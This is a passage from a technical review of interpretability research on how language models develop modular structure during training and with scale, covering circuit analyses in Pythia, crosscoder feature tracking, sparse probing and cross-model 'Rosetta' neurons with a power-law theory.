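Switch Transformer also had early structure that later disappeared. To test whether words with similar meanings relied on the same experts, the researchers measured the rank correlation between word similarity and the number of top experts that two words shared. In the lowest MoE layer, the correlation quickly reached about 0.6 and stayed there. In three higher layers, it peaked at about the same time but then fell to zero, so their early structure was not a rough version of the final one. The researchers suggest that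 higher layers move on to more abstract features.

A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints allows a lot of change over a whole run. If each of the 34 intervals after step 30,000 had a correlation of 0.9 and the changes were independent, the ranking at step 30,000 would correlate at only 0.03 with the final one. The real figure is probably much higher, because the correlations kept rising, but it can't be calculated from the scores for neighbouring checkpoints. Both models were base-sized, so the experiment can't show whether groups settle earlier or later in larger models.

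### Circuits appear at the same token count in small and large models

A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can carry out a task when the rest of the model is made useless for it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through all of Pythia's training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its circuits consist of attention heads and entire feed-forward layers, so the study can't show how work is divided among the neurons inside a layer.

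They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- Name tracking: if John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, predict "Mary".
- Pronouns: use "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence.
- Year comparison: if a war began in 1732, complete its final year with a number above 32.
- Subject–verb agreement: after "the keys on the cabinet", predict "are" rather than "is".

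For each task and checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between parts of the model contributes. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. All other connections carry activations from a corrupted prompt that favours the wrong answer, so a circuit must counteract the effect of those activations to reach 80%.

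Models of different sizes gained the abilities after similar numbers of training tokens. Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On name tracking, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which the team tested only for behaviour, learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the speed at which accuracy improved also levelled off as model size increased.

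The attention heads responsible for each ability formed at about the same time as the ability. Induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, formed in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and the ability to compare years followed immediately. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series (such as "Tuesday" after "Monday"), appeared at a similar time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in name-tracking performance.

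After 2 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model has seen about 29 tokens per parameter, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model about 0.7. Heads don't appear much later in the larger model, as they would if their formation depended on tokens per parameter. Activation sparsity, however, matched better across model sizes at equal tokens per parameter. Different aspects of modularity may therefore track different measures of training progress, and a finding about when heads form may not apply to how sparsely neurons are active.

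Tigges and colleagues think their results support the theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. If so, Pythia models of every size would learn skills on the same schedule because they see the data in the same order. The study can't rule out other features of the shared training recipe as the cause. The four tasks are also easy, and the researchers warn that abilities beyond the reach of small models may follow a different pattern.

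### The heads change but the method stays

After a model acquires an ability, the heads responsible for it can change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer developed it. Performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the model compensates for lost components, as other studies have found when researchers disable heads, but they did not test this.

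They did test whether the method of solving the name task changed along with the heads. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, they found that some heads detect that a name is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and name movers and copy-suppression heads then favour the remaining one. At each later checkpoint of each model, they identified the heads of each type again and measured how much of the effect at each step came from them. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

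This is good evidence that the final step stays the same, and weaker evidence that the two before it do. With a share just over 50%, almost half of the effect comes from heads that don't match the known types, and those heads could be doing something else that changes over time. The 160-million-parameter model also used no heads that detect duplicate tokens, while the other models did.

For anyone who wants to remove an ability, an understanding of the model's method at one checkpoint probably applies to later ones, but a list of heads to disable may go out of date.

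Averaged over checkpoints, the number of parts in a circuit rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for name tracking and for agreement, and 0.9 for comparing years. Tigges and colleagues describe this as more heads taking on the same job in a larger model, instead of each head specialising further. Circuits in larger models also kept more of the same parts from one checkpoint to the next and had fewer sudden changes.

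Larger circuits don't necessarily mean less modularity, because a larger model also has more parts. The 70-million-parameter model has 54 attention heads and feed-forward layers in total, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,056, so a circuit could gain many heads and still take up a smaller share of the model. The number of parts in a circuit matters for finding every copy of an ability. How much removing that ability damages others depends more on whether their circuits use the same heads, which these correlations don't measure.

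### How a crosscoder follows a feature through training

Heads and neurons are easy to match across checkpoints because each keeps its position in the network, but what they represent can change. Two studies from 2025 instead follow features, the directions in a model's activations that represent something in the text. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them. But autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce different dictionaries, and matching their entries is difficult.

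A crosscoder solves this with one list of features for all checkpoints. Let $a^c(x)$ be the vector that checkpoint $c$ produces in a chosen layer for token $x$. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,a^c(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{c}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

The first formula combines the vectors from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations $f(x)$, most of them zero. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from that list, using a separate dictionary $W_{\text{dec}}^c$ for each. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on $f_i(x)\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^c\|$, the activation of feature $i$ times the length of its direction at checkpoint $c$.

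The penalty lets us tell when a feature formed. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, a long direction there would add noise and increase the penalty, so training shrinks the direction towards zero. A feature whose direction has length 0.02 at step 512, 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 2,000 formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this interpretation by training simple classifiers to detect each feature from a checkpoint's activations. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the direction, so features with longer crosscoder directions tended to be easier to detect.

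The crosscoder gives each feature one activation pattern for all checkpoints, so it may split a concept that gradually broadens into one feature that fades and another that appears. Ge and colleagues found such splits only rarely, among very active features.

### Simple features first, complex features over a long period

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints of each. In both models, some features were already present with random weights. These weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Around the same time, most features turned sharply, to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one. After that they rotated slowly, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoints between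 steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing of this change is approximate.

Before the turning point, the models mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Their predictions quickly came close to the true frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value that frequencies alone allow. To see how crowded the features were, the researchers adapted a measure from Elhage and colleagues' toy models. For feature $i$ at one checkpoint, with direction $W_i$ and the same direction scaled to length one, $\hat W_i$, it is

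$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has $D_i=1$. In the pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, each has $D_i=1/2.5=0.4$, and they add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In the Pythia models, the sum of $D_i$ fell before the turning point and rose after it, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Features therefore interfered with each other most when new ones were starting to form, and less as training continued.

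More complex features tended to form later. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme in varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which a feature was strongest. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so complexity is a weak guide to when a feature forms. The order was clearer with rule-based labels in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where features that respond to the previous token formed well before those that respond to repeated sequences or to the wider context.

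The researchers also connected these features to behaviour. For subject–verb agreement across an intervening phrase, features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the phrase or its end formed later. The most important features changed during training, much as heads replaced one another in the circuits. Ablating a few tens of the top features disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

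Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints in more model families. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from models of about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model. They wanted to know which features matter for a task at each stage, so they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$ of each feature, which is how much setting it to zero at checkpoint $c$ would favour the wrong answer. For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

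$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_1}|+|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|+|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_3}|}$$

so a feature with scores of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 had no effect at the first checkpoint and most of its effect at the last.

In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from chance (around 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. The features behind it kept changing. After 1 billion tokens, many responded to particular words or fragments, such as "woman" or the ending "-ists". By 4 billion, features for plural nouns that describe people had appeared, and by 286 billion there were strong features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. OLMo showed a similar shift from specific to abstract features, which continued until 3 trillion tokens. The evidence for this order is partly subjective because the researchers labelled the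 features by hand. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of ablating each feature.

The table compares the timings in Pythia from the three studies.

| What forms | Model size | Tokens (billions) | Step | Share of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement accuracy, from chance to over 90% | 1B | 0.13–4 | 60–1,900 | 0.04–1.3% | Bayazit and colleagues |
| First large wave of features | 160M and 6.9B | about 2 | about 1,000 | 0.7% | Ge and colleagues |
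| Induction heads | up to 2.8B | from about 2 | from 950 | 0.7% | Tigges and colleagues |
| Name-mover heads | up to 2.8B | 2–8 | 950–3,800 | 0.7–2.7% | Tigges and colleagues |
| Previous-token features | 6.9B | 2–10 | 1,000–5,000 | 0.7–3.5% | Ge and colleagues |
| Induction and context-sensitive features | 6.9B | 21–210 | 10,000–100,000 | 7–70% | Ge and colleagues |

The two timings for induction are at least ten times apart, but they measure different things. Tigges and colleagues scored how strongly the heads in a circuit attend to an earlier sequence, while Ge and colleagues looked for features in one middle layer that respond to the repetition. A model could have working induction heads long before that layer develops separate features for repetition. This difference is a reason not to give any ability a single date of formation.

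The early phase appears in the other model families as well as in Pythia. OLMo's accuracy on agreement first jumped sharply at 2 billion tokens and improved again at 4 billion. BLOOM's jumped at the 6-billion-token checkpoint, though few checkpoints exist on either side.

Neither crosscoder study can isolate the effect of size. Ge and colleagues found the same two kinds of feature in their smaller and larger models, but they used a dictionary of 98,304 features for the smaller model and only 32,768 for the larger one. The dictionary sizes could therefore explain differences in how crowded the features were. Bayazit and colleagues' three models are all about the same size. Crosscoder features also come from a layer's whole output, so they show when a model starts to represent something but not when its neurons specialize.

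At 6 billion tokens of training, many of BLOOM's features were specific to one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. Later checkpoints had more features that served several languages, including one that responded to the idea of a boss in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Among the ten most important features for agreement, the number shared between languages dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens for four European languages, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. It remained low for Hindi and Arabic, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation. More training therefore made related languages share more features in BLOOM, which would make grammar in one of them harder to remove without harming the others.

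### Tasks that share neurons before training

All these studies compare later checkpoints with earlier ones, so it matters how much structure a model has at step 0. In *Pre-carved Niches*, a small preprint from September 2026, Li and Li trained a model with Pythia's 410-million-parameter architecture from scratch twice and recorded it at every step. The longer recording covers about 165 steps (roughly 350 million tokens), or 0.1% of Pythia's full run.

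They used 14 tasks in language, theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) and physical reasoning, modelled on those of Han and colleagues. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the 983 most important neurons, 1% of the total. They then measured what fraction of these neurons pairs of tasks shared, which would be 1% by chance.

With random weights, two grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Both require a noun to agree with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. A third version, which puts an adjective before the noun, shared only about 2.8% with either of them. Li and Li's headline figure is that the first two tasks' overlap is 3.6 times a baseline of 4.2%. That baseline is the average overlap of the adjective version with the other two after one training step, so the ratio compares the first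 two tasks' overlap with their overlap with a closely related task, and gives little information about unrelated tasks.

An untrained network can produce this overlap because attribution multiplies how much a neuron's activation changes between two versions of a prompt by how much that neuron affects the answer. Even with random weights, attribution will tend to select the same neurons for prompts that change in the same place and have similar answers. Li and Li could not establish which property of the prompts matters. Inserting an adjective before the noun removed the first layer's contribution entirely, but inserting a random word didn't.

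Any study of shared neurons therefore needs the same measurement on an untrained copy of the model. For example, two grammar tasks might share 15% of their top neurons in a finished model, while a grammar task and a physics task share 3%. If the figures are the same with random weights, the difference reflects the similarity of the prompts, not a grammar module formed in training. Pochinkov and colleagues found something similar in an untrained Mistral. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also tested untrained models, but only with random groups of neurons. They showed that random groups don't make an untrained model look modular, but not whether co-activation groups would. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of the 160-million-parameter model exist from the start, so early layers need this control most.

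Training increased the overlap in Li and Li's model in sudden jumps. The overlap stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps, then jumped by 7 points at step 19 and by 15 points at step 80, reaching 53% to 61%. The other run had two jumps at similar times. The set of shared neurons was unstable. Of the 2,303 neurons that belonged to it at some point in the first 85 steps, 1,124 entered and left at least three times, and only 165 were members at both step 24 and step 80.

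There are several reasons to treat these jumps cautiously. The researchers measured the overlap on different prompt versions at odd and even steps, which adds an artificial fluctuation that repeats every two steps. The second jump is 20 standard deviations with noise estimated from the quiet early steps, but 6 with noise estimated from the whole run. The two runs also differ in numerical precision and possibly in other settings. At step 80 the model had seen only about 170 million tokens. Bayazit and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Pythia was still close to chance on agreement after 128 million, so the overlap may have risen before the model could do the tasks.

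Li and Li propose that overlap between tasks rises above the baseline only in areas the model is learning. In their run, the loss on language tasks was falling while the loss on physical-reasoning tasks barely moved, and the physics tasks shared no more neurons with one another than with other tasks, except at steps 19 to 23. They add that modules for physical reasoning are absent in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and present in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, but they did not measure this. They call it relayed evidence from the official checkpoints, name no study as its source, and describe their own 2.8-billion-parameter experiment as planned.

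A threshold between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters is therefore a hypothesis. Even if it holds, it may be the size at which models learn to answer the physics questions rather than the size at which they become more modular. If the smaller model can't answer the questions, it can't have a module for answering them, and a module would appear at the larger size because the ability does.

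## Do individual neurons become more specialised as models grow?

A small group of neurons becomes more specialised as language models grow, but the typical neuron does not. The specialised neurons tend to recur in independently trained models. Larger models have more of them, but their number grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, so they make up a shrinking share. The evidence for these counts is stronger than the evidence that the neurons become more specialised. Nearly all the evidence comes from finished models, so differences in training progress could explain part of the trend.

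### Sparse probes on seven sizes of Pythia

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to compare Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

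The team trained probes for more than 100 features in ten categories, lowering $k$ from 256 to 1. They scored each probe by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that have the property) and recall (the share of texts with the property that are flagged).

On average, larger models concentrated each feature in fewer neurons. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, but those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

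Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes produce this mixture. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neuron only above a certain model size. Larger models can also split a broad feature between several narrower neurons. A small model might have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online text. No single neuron then detects capitals in general, so the probe's score falls even though each neuron has become more specialised. They left a direct test of splitting to later work.

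A probe's score can also rise because there are more neurons to choose from. The largest of these models has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the best neuron for a feature may improve with size while the typical neuron stays the same.

A single neuron also mattered less in a larger model. The researchers found neurons that were active almost only on French text. Setting one of them to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. This 40-fold drop roughly matches the drop in the neuron's share of the network, though the match may be a coincidence, since it comes from two models and one language. The results still show that a neuron can be selective for an ability without being essential to it.

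The results were less clear in early layers, where the researchers looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many neurons seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly in a purpose-built dataset, but responded to many unrelated phrases in ordinary text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, which is good evidence of superposition in a real language model.

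The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not show this mixture. For one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, 16 of the top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron responds to many other phrases. Some later work on specialisation relies on top-20 lists like this one.

### Do features appear suddenly at certain sizes?

If larger models learn rarer features, some features should appear only past a certain size. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports a sharp threshold of this kind, but it could be an artifact of the method.

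Researchers recorded the vector that the fully trained 12-billion-parameter Pythia model computes at the last token of each of 26,074 multiple-choice questions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on these vectors, allowing only one feature to be active per question. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept those whose labels predicted their activity with an F1 above 0.9 on ten examples. They matched the labels to nine subjects, including physics, law and history, and checked which features were active in smaller models and at earlier checkpoints.

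Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the features, and the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. Almost all of the increase came between 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the share of business features activated rose more gradually.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, under 3% of the features were active in the first 1,000 training steps and over 99% were active at the end. The largest increase, 56 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000, or 21% to 28% of the way through training. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy features appeared early, while history, biology, chemistry and business features were absent until about step 10,000.

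The main difficulty is that the autoencoder learned its features only from the finished 12-billion-parameter model. A smaller model might represent the same concept in a different direction, and the autoencoder would miss it. Sawmya and colleagues therefore rotated each smaller model's vectors to match the large model's as closely as possible. They checked the fit by correlating the similarities between pairs of questions in the two models. This correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. The fit therefore starts to become good at the size where the features seem to appear.

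They describe no such rotation for the checkpoints, although Ge and colleagues found that feature directions in Pythia turn sharply at about step 1,000 and keep rotating afterwards. An early checkpoint could therefore contain a feature that the final autoencoder can't detect.

The measurement also counts only the strongest of 512 features as active on each question, so a few dominant features could make the rest look absent. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the share of active features fell by 32 points before the large rise. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its representations, but the measurement depends on matching directions, so it would also swing this way if the directions moved. The result is weak evidence for a threshold in what models know. It is not evidence about individual neurons, because the vectors combine the output of many layers.

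### Counting neurons that recur in different models

Probes and labelled features depend on categories that people choose. Comparing independently trained models avoids this. A neuron that appears in several of them probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five small GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, 1% to 5% of the neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and these neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

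Dravid and colleagues extended the comparison to models that also differ in architecture and training data. They ran both models in each pair, such as Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, on the same 10 million tokens of the Pile. Because the two models may split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over the text between shared token boundaries. They then computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.

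Two neurons in different models match, and are called Rosetta neurons, if each is the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the opposite model. For example, a Pythia neuron might correlate most strongly with an OPT neuron, at 0.6. If that OPT neuron correlates at 0.8 with a different Pythia neuron, the first Pythia neuron has no match.

The number of Rosetta neurons, $R$, followed a power law in the number of neurons, $N$:

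$$R=c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every comparison, and the fits were very close ($R^2$ around 0.99). The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, 50 times as many neurons give $50^{0.6}\approx10.5$ times as many Rosetta neurons, so the Rosetta share of all neurons falls to $10.5/50$, or 21%, of its original value. The table shows how much this result depends on the exponent.

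| Exponent | Growth in Rosetta neurons for 50 times as many neurons | Their share, relative to the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

The trend was similar when the researchers counted only neurons that had matches in two other models, such as OPT neurons with matches in both Pythia and Qwen2.5. It was also similar when they loosened the definition of a match to include neurons that were among each other's closest few.

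The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so chance matches are a serious concern. If the correlations between two models with $N$ neurons each were independent noise, the probability that a given pair had the highest correlation in both its row and its column of the correlation matrix would be $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ pairs, about half of the neurons in each model would have a match by chance.

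In practice, chance matches were much rarer. Untrained models had few matches, with no trend by model size. When the researchers shuffled the positions of one trained model's activations, so that the two models' activations no longer lined up on the same text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Chance matches may be rare because a few neurons with extreme activations are the nearest counterpart of many others, which would leave few mutual pairs. The controls show that the power law depends on training and on shared responses to text, but they do not show that every match is strong.

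### Is size the cause of the falling share?

Dead neurons could account for part of the fall. A dead neuron can't match anything, so it lowers the share. Every comparison above 1.5 billion parameters includes an OPT model, and Voita and colleagues found more dead neurons in larger OPT models. Dead neurons are unlikely to explain the whole trend, since roughly four-fifths of the largest model's neurons would have to be dead. Matching Pythia directly with Qwen2.5 at the larger sizes would show how much dead neurons contribute.

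The amount of text could also matter. When Dravid and colleagues increased it from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for one pair of models, the set of matches became steadily more stable. If larger models have more neurons for rare patterns, 10 million tokens may contain too few examples to match them, and the count for the largest models would be too low.

Training progress is harder to separate from size. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) held size fixed by following five GPT-2 Small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer.

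The share of universal neurons rose with training, from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers.

Larger Pythia models have seen far fewer tokens per parameter. If that leaves them at an earlier stage of development, it will also lower their share of Rosetta neurons. The rise in GPT-2 Small is about a fifth, much smaller than the fivefold fall across sizes, but it covers only the middle half of training. Dravid and colleagues used only finished models and list the emergence of these neurons during training as an open question. Counting matches at Pythia's checkpoints would help answer it.

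Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating all the others made little difference. This would mean that a model can lose about 95% of its feed-forward neurons almost without harm, which is hard to believe. The comparison needs repeating with equal numbers of each kind.

### Do Rosetta neurons become more selective?

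Dravid and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity by its effect on the vocabulary. They computed the cosine similarity $c_v$ between the neuron's output weights and the vector that the model uses to predict each token $v$. A neuron that strongly favours a few tokens has a few extreme values among its similarities, and excess kurtosis measures how extreme they are:

$$\text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb E_v\big[(c_v-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}-3$$

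Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. The result is zero for a normal distribution.

The average excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. The average for other neurons stayed near zero, and in Pythia it fell. The researchers call this separation the neuron polarisation effect. If the effect is real, then as models grow, it might become easier to remove an ability that relies on Rosetta neurons and harder to remove one that is spread over the other neurons.

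A neuron with high kurtosis isn't necessarily monosemantic. Suppose a neuron's similarities to 50,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, except for 50 tokens with a similarity of 10. The excess kurtosis is about 7.7, whether those 50 tokens are all French words or a mixture of 25 French words and 25 chemical terms.

Kurtosis can also miss specialised neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons in GPT-2 that switch off attention heads or change how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. Such neurons can have a specific function without favouring any small set of words. A few extreme neurons can also raise the mean, so its trend may not describe the typical Rosetta neuron.

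Image models provide some support from a different measure. For each of several hundred neurons, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that activated the neuron most. The proportion judged monosemantic rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 used the 20 images to predict which new images would activate a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its judgements are therefore informative, but they don't account for weaker responses to unrelated features outside the top 20 images.

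The researchers also tested whether Rosetta neurons in larger models respond to more specialised text. They took the 20 passages from the Pile that activated each neuron most, grouped them by source, and divided each group's share of these passages by its share of all the text. As Pythia models got larger, code and mathematics became more over-represented, while the ratios for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift, but random samples of 1,000 other neurons did not.

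All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so extra code does not explain the shift in the larger ones. But the mathematics category consists of one collection of formulaic exercises that makes up about 3% of the text, and scientific papers count as formal writing. The shift is therefore better evidence that Rosetta neurons respond to rigidly structured text than that they specialise in mathematical reasoning. The evidence also relies on top-20 lists, which have the weakness that the "Schönhe" neuron illustrates.

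### One neuron that recognises JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues tested a neuron's selectivity by using it to filter data. From the neurons in Pythia 6.9B that activated most strongly on JavaScript in the Pile, they chose the most active Rosetta neuron. They then applied it to CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript portion contains. For comparison, they did the same with a JavaScript-related neuron from the same layer that was not a Rosetta neuron.

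To see whether the selected code was useful, they trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each selection and measured its perplexity on unseen JavaScript.

| Source of training code | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Other JavaScript-related neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
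| All the true JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

An F1 of 0.98 means that the Rosetta neuron selected almost only JavaScript functions and missed few of them. The other neuron did barely better than chance at finding JavaScript because it also responded to other web code, especially PHP. Training on the functions the Rosetta neuron selected worked as well as training on the true JavaScript functions, within the margin of error.

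This is strong evidence that at least one neuron is highly selective, because the researchers chose it using different data before they ran the filter. But they compared only one neuron of each kind, and the filter only had to distinguish JavaScript from five other languages. They also didn't test a smaller model, so the experiment can't show that size made the neuron selective. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia that responds to the word "return" only in Go code, so much smaller models can also have neurons for particular programming languages.

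### Why would the count grow more slowly than the model?

Dravid and colleagues attribute the power law to competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions improve when it can read the feature clearly. The feature ranked $r$ has importance $w_r=C\,r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta>1$, so importance falls steeply with rank. There are more features than neurons, so most features have to share neurons.

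The isolation $s_r$ of a feature is the variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. At $s_r=3$, the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variance. The model chooses the isolation of each feature to solve

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant.

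The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy reading of its feature. If the feature has variance 1 and the noise has variance $1/s_r$, the reading reduces the feature's remaining variance to $1/(1+s_r)$. For normally distributed signals, this lowers the prediction loss by $\tfrac12\log(1+s_r)$. Raising isolation from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the loss as much as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7. The budget follows from assuming that the total variance of $N$ neurons is at most a fixed multiple of $N$ and that every neuron has some fixed minimum amount of noise.

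At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)=\lambda$ for some constant $\lambda$. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Then $\lambda=C\,r_0^{-\beta}$, and

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{for } r\ge r_0$$

Substituting this into the budget gives

$$\kappa N=\sum_{r<r_0}\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\right]$$

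Because $\beta>1$, the sum of $r^{-\beta}$ stays finite however many terms it has. The right-hand side therefore grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, and $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

The other features in a neuron differ from model to model, so a feature yields a Rosetta neuron only if its isolation is at least some threshold $\tau$. If a feature has isolation $s$ in both models and the interference is unrelated, its two neurons have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, which is 0.75 at $s=3$. Features have $s_r\ge\tau$ up to rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$. This is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

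For example, with $\beta=2$, $\tau=3$ and $r_0=10$, features 1 to 5 pass the threshold, and the total isolation is 145. Doubling the number that pass requires $r_0=20$, which raises the total isolation to 618. Twice as many Rosetta neurons therefore require 4.3 times as many neurons, and this factor approaches 4 as models grow.

The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ values of 2 to 1.4. The theory does not predict these values, because nobody measured feature importance independently.

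The same allocation predicts polarisation, in which the average isolation of Rosetta neurons grows as $N^{1-1/\beta}$ while the average for the remaining features shrinks towards zero. If $1/\beta = 0.6$, a model with 50 times as many neurons has 10.5 times as many Rosetta neurons, each 4.8 times as isolated on average, so their total isolation also grows 50-fold. The best allocation always uses the whole budget, so the average isolation per neuron is $\kappa$ at every size. In this theory, growth makes some neurons more specialised but not the average neuron.

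### How much does the theory explain?

The theory's main weakness is how unevenly it distributes isolation across features. In the example with $r_0=20$, the most important feature has an isolation of 399, or 65% of the total. Under the theory's own variance limit, a single neuron would then need about two-thirds of the network's allowed activation variance. This share stays above 60% however large the network gets, which is implausible for a real language model.

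The theory gives a sublinear power law only if the best neurons can become more isolated without limit. Suppose that no neuron's isolation can exceed 24. The most important features then stop at that limit, and the rest of the budget goes to features further down the ranking. The total isolation is 70 with $r_0=10$ and 149 with $r_0=20$. Doubling the number of Rosetta neurons then requires only 2.1 times as many neurons, and this factor approaches 2 as models grow. With any fixed limit, the number of Rosetta neurons would eventually grow in proportion to model size, and their share would stop falling.

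Dravid and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with up to 131,072 neurons and recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. But they built the predicted isolation of each feature into the simulated neurons, so the simulations show that their matching procedure would detect such a pattern, not whether training produces it.

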